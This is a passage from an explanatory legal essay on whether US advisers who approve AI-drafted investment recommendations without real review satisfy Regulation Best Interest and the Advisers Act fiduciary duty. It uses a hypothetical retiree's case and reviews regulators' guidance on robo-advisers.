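# Does a licensed adviser who approves AI investment recommendations without real review meet the duty to act in the client's best interest?

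## The licensed adviser, the AI tool and the duty between them

In the United States, people who recommend investments to private clients for a living need a licence, which carries a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. The duty presupposes that someone studies the client and the product and forms a view. Software now does much of that work. An AI tool, meaning any software that produces a recommendation for a named client, whether by fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model, can draft the advice. A licensed person then approves the draft, and the client receives it under that person's name. Firms call this arrangement a human in the loop. Approving a draft without forming any judgement of it is commonly called rubber-stamping, and it is far from clear that such approval satisfies the duty.

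### Who gives the advice and who polices it

Retail investors, private individuals investing for themselves and their households, get advice from two professions. Broker's representatives work for broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers, and have traditionally earned commissions. Investment advisers sell the advice itself, usually for a yearly fee set as a percentage of the client's portfolio. Many people hold both licences, so the same person may act as a broker on one call and as an investment adviser on the next. Here, "adviser" on its own means anyone in either profession.

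The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, writes the main rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers and inspects both kinds of firm. Broker-dealers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and the SEC oversees. FINRA can fine representatives or bar them from the business, but it has no such authority over investment advisers. Larger advisers register with the SEC, and smaller ones, broadly those managing less than $100 million, register with the states. State regulators also license individuals in both professions, and some states add their own standards.

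### The two duties

Brokers work under Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), an SEC rule in force since June 30, 2020. FINRA's page *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* explains that the rule applies to broker-dealers and the people associated with them when they recommend a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer. They must act in the customer's best interest and may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's. The rule imposes obligations of disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. The care obligation bears most directly on approving a draft, because the broker must work diligently enough to have good grounds for believing both that the recommendation could serve some retail customers well and that it serves this particular customer's best interest. By July 2026, FINRA's list of its own disciplinary actions involving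 Reg BI or its companion disclosure form had more than a hundred entries, and the SEC had brought about thirty more actions.

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, an obligation the law places on people who manage the affairs of others. The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but the Act does not define it, so courts and the SEC have developed it from older principles of equity. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice to be in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser either to remove a conflict of interest or to disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Arthur Laby, the SEC writes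 that the duty requires an adviser "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". Good faith is not a complete defence, because section 206(2) of the Act, one of the antifraud provisions through which the SEC enforces the duty, covers simple negligence. The SEC therefore need not prove that an adviser meant harm.

When someone holds both licences, the capacity in which they act decides which duty applies. Broadly, Reg BI governs a recommendation in a brokerage account, and the fiduciary duty governs advice in an advisory account. The largest practical difference is how long the duties last. A broker's duty ends with the recommendation unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, while an investment adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. This difference matters less for approving an AI draft than for most of an adviser's other work, because approval turns the draft into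 advice, and whichever duty governs applies at that moment. The term "best-interest duty" can therefore cover both, except where the law treats them differently.

Neither kind of duty falls on the software itself. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports the view of Andrew Lo, who directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Lo thinks AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers but lacks a fiduciary duty and the capacity to suffer for its mistakes as a human adviser would. A registered firm that lets software advise clients directly, as with robo-advisers, carries the duty itself. In the more common arrangement, where a licensed adviser approves the software's recommendations, the firm still carries the duty, but a regulator can also question, fine or bar the adviser. Much of the comfort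 that clients and firms take from the adviser's involvement depends on the adviser having actually reviewed the recommendations.

### How many advisers use AI, and for what

Most US advisers now use AI in some form. *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short* (Almazora, 2026) reports on a survey by Morningstar, the investment research firm, of 501 US advisers at brokerages and investment advisory firms. In July and August 2026, 80% of them used AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Charles Schwab's *2026 RIA & AI Research Study* (2026) surveyed only independent investment advisers who keep their clients' assets at Schwab. Of the 533 questioned in October 2025, 63% used AI and 11% were firmly against it. The two samples differ too much to treat the difference between 63% and 80% as a trend.

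Advisers use AI mostly for office work. In the Morningstar survey, 43% of advisers use it for internal tasks such as meeting summaries and email drafts, 36% for brainstorming, 35% for research and due diligence and 33% for messages to clients. Charles Schwab's press release *Schwab Study Reveals RIA AI Adoption More Than Doubles* (2026) reports similar use for note-taking and email drafting, and adds that only about one in ten of the advisers who use AI, or roughly 6% of everyone surveyed, have fully built it into their business strategy. Williams (2026), in *Advisors want more client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?*, describes a survey by Vanguard and the research firm Escalent in which administrative tasks also dominate.

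There is little evidence on how many advisers use AI to draft recommendations. Only 18% of the advisers in Morningstar's survey rate AI tools as highly reliable for investment recommendations or portfolio decisions, but this measures trust, and the headline results of these surveys do not include how many advisers let a tool draft recommendations anyway. The closest figure, the 35% who use AI for research and due diligence, combines reading a fund's documents with choosing a fund for a client. The surveys may also undercount AI use. Advisers have for years used software that matches a risk questionnaire to a model portfolio, and respondents who take "AI" to mean chatbots may well leave it out.

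AI-drafted recommendations are probably still a minority practice under that name, but the trend is toward more automation. *AI adoption may be rising, but advisors still 'scratching the surface'* (Rogers, 2026) quotes Lauren Wilkinson of Vanguard, who expects firms to move from AI that assists with tasks to AI that automates them. In RIA Channel's *Schwab's Alison Dooher On Unlocking Strategic Advantage Through AI* (2026), Dooher says that most advisers still prefer tools to agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, and keep a human closely involved. The 18% figure weakens the position of advisers who approve recommendations without real review, because an adviser who doubts that a tool is reliable has more reason to check its drafts and a poor excuse if a bad one gets through.

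### "SI" in the regulators' papers

Recent SEC documents use a different term for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". In the technology industry, "superintelligence" refers to a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but the order uses the term more broadly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its definition, which is the US Code's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This definition covers ordinary portfolio tools.

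The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that existing statutes and regulations remain unchanged until Congress or an agency amends them. This applies to Reg BI and the Advisers Act.

The SEC's Division of Examinations, which inspects firms and can refer its findings for enforcement, already lists "super intelligence" among the emerging technologies it will examine. The term appears in its priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, which cover more than 34,000 registered firms and other entities (SEC, 2026). The priorities also include investment advisers' fiduciary obligations and the sale of complex and illiquid products to retail investors. Brokers face new Reg BI reviews, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. Examiners could raise an empty review of AI drafts under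 any of these headings, though none is specifically about it. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, cites a law firm's observation that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their use of AI towards how they defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks. Hunter also notes that the division wants AI to supplement its own staff's judgement, not replace it. That rule doesn't bind advisers, but it shows how the agency thinks about the same problem in its own work.

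### From the client's file to the client

Firms arrange the work differently, but an AI-drafted recommendation usually goes through five stages, and how much the adviser sees varies from stage to stage.

The process begins with the client's file, where the firm records an investment profile covering her finances, needs, time horizon, risk tolerance and goals. Some of this information is in fixed fields on a form, and the rest is in emails, meeting notes and the adviser's memory. At this stage the adviser knows more about the client than anyone else at the firm, from having talked to her.

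The firm's systems then send part of the file to the tool, a step the adviser normally doesn't see. The firm and the software vendor have already decided which fields the tool reads and which products it may choose from. The tool receives a remark from a phone call only if somebody types it into the right field, or if note-taking software transcribes the call and the firm has connected the transcript to the tool. Note-taking, the most common use of AI in the surveys, could in principle close this gap, but the adviser may never have asked whether the transcripts reach the tool.

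Next the tool produces a draft, typically a proposed trade, an amount and a few sentences of reasons. The adviser sees this draft but not the lower-ranked options or the items missing from the client's data, unless the firm has chosen to display them. The reasons also call for some caution, because a language model may have written them after another program picked the product. In that case they are a plausible explanation of the choice, not a record of how the software made it.

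The draft recommendation waits in a queue until the adviser approves, edits or rejects it, and the system logs the adviser's name, the decision and the time. The adviser largely chooses how much to look at before deciding. The full file is often a click or two away, but a hurried adviser can decide without opening it.

Finally, the recommendation reaches the client, who sees her adviser's name but cannot easily tell how long he spent on it. In a brokerage account, she must normally still agree to the trade, but in a discretionary account, where she has authorised an investment adviser to trade without asking each time, his approval is the last human check before the trade.

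### Rosa's $200,000

Rosa is 68 and retired. An AI tool drafts a recommendation that she move $200,000 from bank deposits into a private-credit fund. Such funds lend directly to companies instead of buying traded bonds, so they tend to pay more than a deposit, but their loans are hard to sell quickly. This fund has a five-year lock-up, during which Rosa cannot take her money out. She has told her adviser by phone that she will need $80,000 next year, which was to come from the same deposits. Nobody entered the call in her file, and the tool has no record of it. The adviser approves 60 such drafts in 90 minutes, including Rosa's.

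That is 90 seconds a draft on average. He could have spent ten minutes on Rosa's and a few seconds on several others, but suppose he just glanced at the page and pressed the button. Rosa would lock up her money for five years, though she needs two fifths of it within one.

Rosa's file shows a large cash balance earning little and no planned withdrawals. A fund with a higher income is a defensible idea for such a client, so even a careful reviewer who checked the draft only against the file would approve it. The error appears when someone compares the draft with the phone call. Rosa could do that herself if she understood what a lock-up means and thought to object, but she pays an adviser partly so that she doesn't have to. The adviser is the only person at the firm who knows about both the draft and the call.

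The product in this example is realistic. In the Morningstar survey, 40% of advisers now offer private-market investments, and 41% say limited liquidity makes them difficult to assess. Hunter notes that many private-credit investors have lately asked for their money back. SEC examiners plan to look at advisers who recommend illiquid products. The numbers of drafts and minutes are invented to make it clear that the review was empty.

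If Rosa had never made that call, the fund might have suited her well enough, but the adviser's approval would have been just as thin. Poorly reviewed advice can still be suitable, so her case raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the adviser met his duty in law, so that the SEC, FINRA or a court applying Reg BI or the fiduciary duty to those 90 seconds would find no breach. The second is whether he met it in substance, so that Rosa received what the duty is meant to give her.

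## What the duty of care asks of the person who signs

Whether Rosa's adviser legally met his duty depends mainly on the duty of care. A regulator would ask what he understood about the fund, what he knew about Rosa and how he used that knowledge before he approved the recommendation. The firm might reply that his ignorance doesn't matter because it had tested the tool and so had its own good grounds for the advice. That reply works only if the duty lets a firm understand a recommendation on behalf of the adviser who makes it.

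### The care obligation, part by part

According to the SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), a broker must meet all four of Reg BI's obligations to comply, and a customer cannot waive the rule's protection. Full disclosure therefore doesn't make up for poor care, and Rosa's consent to the trade doesn't excuse a careless recommendation.

The care obligation in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the government's online copy of the rule, covers the firm itself and any "natural person who is an associated person" of it. Associated persons include a firm's partners, officers, managers and employees, so Rosa's adviser is one if he acts as a broker's representative. When they make a recommendation, those covered must exercise reasonable diligence, care and skill in considering the product, the customer and any series of trades.

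Brokers must understand a product's potential risks, rewards and costs, and they need reasonable grounds for thinking that it could serve the best interest of some retail customers. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release that adopted and explained the rule, treats these as separate requirements, so a broker can break the rule by failing to understand a product even if it would have suited many people. How much diligence is reasonable depends on how complex and risky the product is and how well the broker already knows it. An adviser who has spent a day on a fund's documents needn't do so again for every client, so if the 60 drafts in his queue draw on the same eight funds, he may have done most of this work before he opens the first.

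Work on the customer doesn't carry over in the same way, because the broker needs separate grounds for each customer to believe that the advice serves her best interest, given her investment profile, and doesn't put the firm's or the representative's interest ahead of hers. The profile includes liquidity needs, which FINRA, in its published answers on its older suitability rule, explains as the customer's wish or obligation to turn investments into cash quickly without significant loss. It also includes anything else she discloses to the firm or its representative in connection with a recommendation. The SEC expects a broker who knows, or has reason to believe, that a profile has changed to make a reasonable effort to update it.

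The SEC also thinks a broker generally should consider reasonably available alternatives, meaning other options the firm offers that might serve the same purpose. The broker doesn't have to examine every product on a large platform or find the best one. But if every option the broker considers conflicts with the customer's profile, recommending the least bad of them still breaks the rule.

Lastly, the broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each trade would be acceptable on its own. Regulators look at how often the account turns over, how much it must earn to cover its costs, and whether the broker keeps selling one holding to buy another. An adviser who reviews drafts one at a time in an approval queue may approve a client's fourth switch of the year without noticing the other three. When an industry group asked the SEC to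 look only at the trades recommended by a single representative, the agency refused, because firms could then spread excessive trading across several people. It replied that "both the firm and their associated persons have to comply".

### The investment adviser's version

The fiduciary duty has no such list. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC asks an investment adviser for a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, a reasonable belief that the advice serves them, and an investigation of the investment thorough enough that the adviser does not rely on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". Rosa's draft fails on that last point because it rests on a file that omits the $80,000 she needs next year. The SEC excuses advisers whose clients mislead them, but that exception doesn't apply here because Rosa told her adviser the truth.

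Simple negligence is enough under section 206(2), so the SEC would only have to show that a reasonably careful adviser would have done more. Section 206(1) requires scienter, meaning a guilty state of mind. An adviser who overlooks one phone call is nowhere near that, but one who routinely approves drafts unread while telling clients that he reviews them is much closer, because courts have often accepted extreme recklessness as a form of scienter.

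Both regimes judge the adviser on the grounds he had when he gave the advice. The SEC says that it will evaluate compliance "not in hindsight", so a careful adviser is protected if his recommendation later loses money, and a careless one cannot defend himself by showing that the investment did well. The agency adds that the process matters more when the match between customer and product looks less reasonable on its face. A five-year lock-up for a 68-year-old living off her savings at least calls for an explanation.

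### What the SEC's staff wrote in 2023

The SEC's April 2023 *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligations of brokers and investment advisers gives the fullest official guidance on the individual professional's responsibility. The staff say that professionals cannot rely solely on their firm's review of the products on its approved list. Firms must understand what they recommend, but professionals "remain responsible for personally understanding" an investment before they recommend it.

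The staff had human colleagues in mind, but their answer fits AI drafts at least as well. A firm that puts a fund on its list has concluded that the fund is right for some clients. A draft addressed to Rosa adds the conclusion that the fund is right for her. If an adviser cannot simply rely on the firm's conclusion about the fund, he has even less excuse for relying on the software's conclusion about a client, since he knows her and the software has only her file.

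FINRA is slightly more lenient. It agrees that approval by a firm's product committee is not enough, but it generally lets a representative rely on the firm's "fair and balanced explanation" of a product's risks and rewards. The representative must inquire further if he is still uncertain or has reason to think the explanation is incomplete or wrong. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because reading a good explanation gives him an understanding of the product that learning of its approval does not. The few sentences of reasons in an AI draft could serve as such an explanation if they cover the lock-up as candidly as the yield and the adviser reads them.

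In the bulletin, the SEC staff also say they think the comparison of alternatives should begin early, "rather than as a retroactive exercise" after someone has already decided what to recommend. They describe starting with a broad range of investments that generally fit the client's profile and narrowing it to a few that the professional compares closely. For example, they say that for an investor with a high need for liquidity, the professional should consider excluding long-term investments that are hard to sell. Applied to Rosa's real circumstances, that step would have removed the private-credit fund before anyone looked at its yield.

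Staff bulletins have no legal force, as the staff say in their first footnote, and the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved this one. A court could disagree with all of it. But the guidance on personally understanding a product has more legal support than the guidance on comparing alternatives early. For the first, the staff cite the text of Reg BI and settled enforcement cases. They present the second as their own view, and it goes further than the Commission's statement that brokers generally should consider alternatives. The SEC could build a case on an adviser's failure to understand a product, but a case based only on when he compared the alternatives would be much weaker.

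### Reviewing a finished draft

Taken at face value, the staff's view of timing counts against any review that begins with a finished draft, because any alternatives the adviser considers come after the software has selected the recommendation.

Firms can fairly reply that a draft is only a proposal, and that nobody has recommended anything to Rosa until her adviser approves it. The tool may also have compared 200 products before it produced the draft, in which case the comparison did begin early, though no person did it. The SEC accepts that a firm with a large platform may use a reasonable method to limit the alternatives it considers for a customer, and that passage does not rule out software.

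The answer covers the early narrowing of alternatives better than the final choice. The staff want someone to compare the remaining alternatives against the investor's profile, and the tool can only do that using the data it receives. For Rosa, those data were wrong on the one point that mattered. Someone who knows about the phone call has to repeat at least the last step of the comparison.

Whether the adviser can do that depends largely on the design of the screen. If the draft lists the three runners-up with their costs and exit terms, he can reconsider the choice in a few minutes with the call in mind, and he may well notice that a Treasury bill maturing next year suits Rosa better than any fund. If it shows one product and a paragraph in its favour, he has to find the alternatives himself, and few advisers with 59 other drafts waiting will do so. The worst habit is to accept the draft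 and then look up two other funds so that the notes mention some alternatives, which is the retroactive exercise the staff had in mind.

### Whom each duty binds

Under Reg BI, the disclosure and care obligations bind both the firm and its associated persons, while the conflict and compliance obligations bind only the firm. The SEC or FINRA could therefore charge Rosa's adviser personally with a lack of care. It would have to charge the firm for a fault in the design of the approval queue, and it could bring both charges.

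The SEC derives the Advisers Act's fiduciary duty from section 206, which addresses the "investment adviser", legally usually the firm. The section covers advisers registered with the SEC, registered with a state or exempt from registration. An employee who approves drafts is normally a "supervised person" of the firm. The SEC mainly charges such people with aiding or causing the firm's breach, but it can treat someone who controls a firm as an adviser in their own right.

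The SEC does pursue individuals. Its interpretation cites a 2016 opinion that held Larry Grossman, a principal of a registered firm, liable over offshore funds he had recommended to clients. SEC staff also cite a 2021 settlement with Frontier Wealth Management and its representative Shawn Sokolosky, who had recommended a fund without adequately understanding its strategy, investments and risks. On the advisory side, the case for a personal duty therefore rests more on enforcement practice than on the words of the statute. Settlements are weak authority because no court has tested them.

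### Must the signer understand, or only the firm?

The argument that rubber-stamping breaches the duty runs like this:

1. The care obligation applies to the individual who makes a recommendation as well as to the firm.
2. An adviser who approves a draft for a client makes a recommendation.
3. Whoever makes a recommendation must use reasonable diligence to understand it and to have a reasonable basis for thinking it serves this client.
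4. An adviser who approves a draft without forming any judgement has used no such diligence.

It follows that he is in breach, however good the advice.

It is hard to dispute that Reg BI applies to individuals. The conflict and compliance paragraphs refer only to "the broker or dealer", so the SEC knew how to leave individuals out when it wanted to. In 2022 it sued Western International Securities and five of the firm's representatives under the care obligation.

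To decide whether a communication is a recommendation, the SEC asks whether an investor could reasonably take it as a "call to action" and gives weight to how closely it fits the individual customer. A proposal that Rosa move $200,000 into a named fund, sent under her adviser's name with his approval, easily qualifies. The firm could claim that it makes the recommendation and the adviser merely passes it on, but that would leave unclear what Rosa is paying the adviser for.

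The claim that the adviser used no diligence is a factual one, and it will sometimes be false. If he studied the fund last month and spoke to the client yesterday, he may need only a minute to see that a draft is right. The argument therefore applies only to approvals made without diligence, and an approval log can't identify these because it records only how fast he approved.

Defenders of the firm accept most of this but dispute that each person who makes a recommendation must do the work personally. They point first to the word "or" in the rule, which treats the care obligation as satisfied if "the broker, dealer, or natural person" exercises the necessary diligence. On a literal reading, the firm's diligence is enough. The disclosure obligation opens with the same phrase, and there the firm can plainly meet the obligation for both itself and its representative, since it sends out a standard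 document and nobody expects each representative to write another.

They also argue that a firm exercises diligence through its systems. If it has tested a tool on thousands of client files, measured its errors and corrected them, it has arguably taken more care over each recommendation than a tired adviser at the end of a queue. The SEC already lets robo-advisers operate under the ordinary fiduciary duty, so a firm can have a reasonable basis in this way, and it would be strange if adding an inattentive human made the same advice unlawful. Finally, the rule requires a reasonable basis but doesn't require anyone to consciously go through the reasons, so an adviser can have good grounds in a file he hasn't opened.

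The same list of persons, joined by the same "or", opens the general obligation to act in the customer's best interest. If "or" meant that the firm's understanding could replace the representative's, it would also mean that a representative may put his own interest first as long as his firm behaves well, and nobody thinks that. The more natural reading is that the list identifies everyone the rule covers. The rule's history supports this reading. The SEC built the product part of the care obligation on FINRA's suitability rule, and FINRA's *2111. Suitability* has a similar "or", requiring diligence that gives "the member or associated person" an understanding of the risks and rewards, where "member" means the firm. Yet FINRA has never let the firm's understanding replace the representative's. It holds that an individual broker who doesn't understand a product can breach the rule even after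 the firm's committee has approved it.

The comparison with disclosure is better, but it only partly supports the firm's position. One person can do research for another, just as one person can deliver a document for another, but the research helps the other person understand only if they absorb it. Firms may therefore delegate diligence work, including to software, but they still need an adviser who understands the result.

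The robo-adviser comparison is the firm's best point, and it shows that a firm with a well-tested tool may meet its own duty. But the adviser's duty is separate from the firm's. When he signs the advice, he becomes a second recommender, and the client is entitled to rely on him. His carelessness doesn't make the firm's advice unlawful, but it breaches his own duty, and the firm may have to answer for that breach as his employer.

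The SEC wrote that the assessment must rest on information reasonably known to the associated person through "her reasonable diligence, care, and skill", which bears on whether she can rely on grounds in a file she never opened. It also warned that an associated person cannot use a large platform as an excuse for not properly understanding what they recommend. Both statements come from the Commission itself, so they carry more weight than the staff's. But in most of the release, "broker-dealer" means the firm and its people together, so many of the sentences that require a broker-dealer to understand a product don't specify who must understand it.

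The firm's argument is stronger for investment advisers, because section 206 applies to the firm. But a 2022 settlement, which the SEC staff cite in the bulletin, weakens that argument. The SEC found that UBS Financial Services had violated section 206(2) because its representatives did not sufficiently understand the downside risk of a complex options strategy, and so lacked a reasonable belief that it was in their clients' best interest. UBS could not rely on expertise elsewhere in the company. The SEC has applied the duty this way, though a court might disagree.

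The personal reading is clearly stronger for brokers and probably stronger for investment advisers. The firm reading still holds in a narrower form, which allows the firm to do most of the research and may protect the firm itself when a representative fails to do his part.

### Four cases

Rosa's case does not depend on the dispute. The adviser failed if he had to understand the recommendation himself, because he ignored something he knew, and if the firm's basis is enough, the firm didn't have one. The definition of a client's profile includes liquidity needs and covers what she tells "the broker, dealer, or a natural person" who works there, so the firm cannot treat the tool's data as all it knew. A liquidity need counts however the firm learns of it, though the firm's lawyers might object that Rosa mentioned the $80,000 in a call about something else, and so not "in connection with a recommendation".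 Forgetting doesn't help the adviser much either, because it is plainly negligent to hear that a retired client needs $80,000 next year and fail to write it down.

Now suppose that Rosa never made the call and has no such need. On the firm reading, a well-tested tool matched a reasonable product to an accurate file, and there is no breach. On the personal reading, the adviser is in breach unless he already understood the fund and knew enough about Rosa to see that it suited her. But even the firm's position is weaker than it looks, because both regimes call for heightened scrutiny of high-risk products, and the staff include private placements, a common way of selling private-credit funds, among those that may need it. A file may show no planned withdrawals only because nobody asked about them, and a careful adviser would ask before tying up a 68-year-old's savings for five years.

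On the SEC's and FINRA's accounts, an adviser breaches the care obligation by approving advice he couldn't explain, even if the advice is sound. Say the tool recommends municipal bonds to a client in a high tax bracket. They suit her because the interest is generally free of federal income tax, but her adviser doesn't know that and approves the draft because the yield looks decent. She has lost nothing and will probably never complain. The SEC doesn't need to prove a loss, but it has little reason to spend its time on a case without one, so breaches of this kind will mostly go unpunished. The rule still matters because the adviser will approve the same bonds, for the same reason, when the tool proposes them for the next client's retirement account, where the tax exemption is worthless and the lower yield only reduces the client's return.

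An adviser who understands the fund but not why the tool chose it is in a much better position. The care obligation requires him to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what he recommends, but it doesn't mention how the recommendation was produced. If he knows the fund and the client and has compared the fund with a few sensible alternatives, he has his own basis for recommending it, even if he can't explain the tool's reasoning. He doesn't have to show that the fund was the best one available. But he must also have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation doesn't put the firm's interest ahead of the client's, and a tool might rank a fund first because the firm earns more on it. He can't learn that by studying the fund, so he has to find out from the firm how the tool ranks its products.

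## Automated advice with no human reviewer

Rosa could have used a robo-adviser instead of her adviser. She would have answered some questions online and received a portfolio that nobody at the firm had looked at, which US law allows. Regulators spent several years working out what such a firm must do in place of human review, and their answers show how much of the best-interest duty depends on a person.

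### The doubts in Massachusetts

The most sceptical regulator was the Massachusetts Securities Division, which registers the state's smaller investment advisers. In a policy statement of April 1, 2016, it wrote that fully automated robo-advisers in their usual form "may be inherently unable" to meet the duty the state expects of its registered advisers. The full text is in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), the law firm Morgan Lewis' collection of regulators' papers, along with the main FINRA and SEC documents of 2016 and 2017.

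The division objected mainly to how little these firms learned about their clients. The firms based their advice on a short online questionnaire, typically didn't ask about assets held elsewhere, and often left clients to report changes in their lives. They didn't verify the answers, so they could not tell whether a client was a child or had diminished mental capacity. Clients had to judge whether the service suited them. The client agreements disclaimed the duties that the firms had not performed, and many made clients responsible for any losses in their accounts.

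All of this concerned particular firms' practices, and better practices could have fixed it. In a footnote, the division conceded that nothing in the law prevents an internet-based adviser from working the way a traditional one does. It added that nothing in the law guarantees "that human contact will discharge an adviser's fiduciary duty". So even the regulator that most distrusted automated advice did not think a person's involvement was enough to meet the duty.

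The statement covers only firms that register with the state, and most of the popular robo-advisers had registered with the SEC. The Massachusetts Securities Division said it would judge applicants case by case until regulators settled on a proper framework for automated advice. Its *Policy Statements* page still listed the document in January 2026.

### What federal regulators accepted

FINRA's March 2016 *Report on Digital Investment Advice* divides the software into "client-facing" tools, which customers use themselves, and "financial professional-facing" tools, which advisers use. Some firms offered client-facing tools with no person involved, and FINRA did not object to that in itself. It wrote that the same core principles for profiling a customer apply whether the advice comes from a professional or an algorithm. The report was still on FINRA's website in January 2026, with the caveat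 that it creates no new legal requirements. It explains the old suitability rule. Reg BI has since replaced that rule for recommendations to retail customers, but kept its main requirements and added to them.

Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from FINRA's findings. NAPA, a trade association for advisers to retirement plans, described an analysis that treated a trained professional's judgement as a necessary part of the fiduciary standard. FINRA had found that, typically, only tools made for professionals analysed a client's whole portfolio. According to the analysis, a robo-adviser that cannot do this cannot perform a critical function of a fiduciary. But FINRA was describing what tools did at the time, and it has no authority over investment advisers, so its findings could not settle what their fiduciary duty requires.

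In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance saying that robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers (SEC, 2017). They made suggestions about disclosure, client questionnaires and compliance programmes, but did not suggest that a person should review each recommendation. One of their sample disclosures tells clients that the firm's staff "oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account".

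The SEC itself took the same position in 2019, writing in a footnote to its interpretation of the fiduciary duty that automated advisers are subject to all the requirements of the Advisers Act, including the duty to their clients. The footnote also refers readers to the staff's 2017 guidance, which gives that paper more standing than most staff documents. The footnote is the firmest federal statement on the subject, and it is inconsistent with the view that software-only advice is in itself a breach.

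The law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) summarises what SEC examiners reported in November 2021 about firms giving automated advice. Nearly all the firms they examined received a letter listing deficiencies. Many had not tested whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives, and some relied on questionnaires that collected only a few data points. More than half had client documents with clauses limiting their liability in ways that could conflict with the fiduciary duty. The examiners suggested tailored compliance programmes, regular testing and tighter control of the code. The alert records staff observations and is not binding. The SEC's enforcement cases against robo-advisers, including the one against Schwab, have likewise mostly concerned misleading statements and weak compliance.

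Dechert thought some of the examiners' expectations were too rigid. In its view, regulators built the rules around human trustworthiness and tended to treat the strengths of automated advice, its scale and consistency, as a failure to treat clients individually. Massachusetts, like the examiners, had doubted that a few answers on a form could produce personal advice.

The SEC (2024) went furthest, in a rule about registration. Since 2002, a small adviser that would normally register with the states has been able to register with the SEC instead if it advises clients through an interactive website. It could also advise up to 14 clients a year by other means, until the SEC removed that allowance and required all advice to come through a working website. According to the National Law Review, firms had to comply by March 31, 2025, and ineligible firms had to withdraw and register with one or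 more states by June 29, 2025. A firm that uses this exemption would now put its registration at risk if an employee worked out a client's advice by phone. The exemption determines who supervises a firm and does not change its fiduciary duty, but the SEC would probably not have reserved a form of registration for software-only advice if it thought such advice broke the law. A small robo-adviser that fails the new test may also have to register in Massachusetts, where the 2016 statement still applies.

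No later rule on AI has changed this. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for new guidance. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain how the agency views investment advice given through AI agents. The regulators wrote their robo-adviser guidance for services that use questionnaires and model portfolios, and it is less clear how that guidance applies to an agent that talks to clients and trades for them.

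Even a fully automated service needs some people. Every registered investment adviser must appoint a chief compliance officer. A firm that manages near-identical portfolios for many clients may also count as an unregistered investment fund. To avoid this, many firms rely on Rule 3a-4 under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which requires them, among other things, to give clients access to staff who know their accounts. The 2021 examiners criticised firms that offered only technical support. These staff don't have to approve the advice.

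### How software is supposed to meet the duty

A robo-adviser has to know its client, have grounds for its advice and keep both up to date. It does this through the design of the service, because no person reviews each client's case.

The questionnaire replaces the first meeting, and the client-facing tools that FINRA reviewed had between four and twelve questions. Of the three questionnaires FINRA reproduced, only one included a question about when the customer would need the money. On the other two, Rosa would have had nowhere to enter the $80,000 she needs next year. The SEC's staff suggest that firms consider whether the questions elicit enough information, whether clients can understand them and what happens when the answers conflict. The software could point out a conflict to the client or flag it for someone at the firm to follow up. FINRA found that some firms averaged contradictory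 answers, which it calls a poor practice because the customer may end up with more risk than she can tolerate. It is better to ask the customer about the contradiction or, failing that, to use the more cautious answer.

The firm bases its advice on a general rule, for example that clients who give certain answers should hold a certain portfolio. The firm has to be able to defend that rule and show that the software follows it. Defensible rules can differ widely. In a 2015 comparison cited by FINRA, the research firm Cerulli Associates found that seven digital advisers recommended portfolios with anywhere from 51% to 90% in stocks for the same hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. A firm doesn't have to show that its figure is the only right one, but it should know which assumptions produced it.

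Testing then shows whether the software does what the firm intended. The SEC's staff suggest testing before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, checking whether changes to the code could harm clients, and overseeing any outside company that supplies the software. In 2021, SEC examiners described firms that tested at least quarterly and involved people other than the programmers. Testing matters more here than in a traditional practice because a mistake in the software can affect every client who gives the same answers. Such a mistake is also easier to find, since the firm can run thousands of imaginary clients through the software and look for odd results. Language models make testing harder because they can give different answers to the same question, so a firm would have to test each case several times.

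Monitoring covers changes after the first recommendation. The examiners faulted firms that did not periodically ask clients whether their circumstances had changed. They also described exception reports, which flag unusual accounts for a person to review. A firm can therefore meet its duty by having people review only the flagged accounts.

A robo-adviser can also limit the services it offers. According to the SEC, the fiduciary duty depends on the scope of the relationship, which the adviser and client can set by agreement if the adviser makes full disclosure and the client gives informed consent. They cannot waive the duty, so a clause saying the firm will not act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Advisers Act. Limiting the scope partly answers the Massachusetts objection, because a firm may decline to provide a full financial plan. It remains responsible for whether its portfolio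 suits the client. FINRA adds that a good firm asks questions to identify people whose needs software can't meet and refers them to a professional.

### The same tool with an adviser attached

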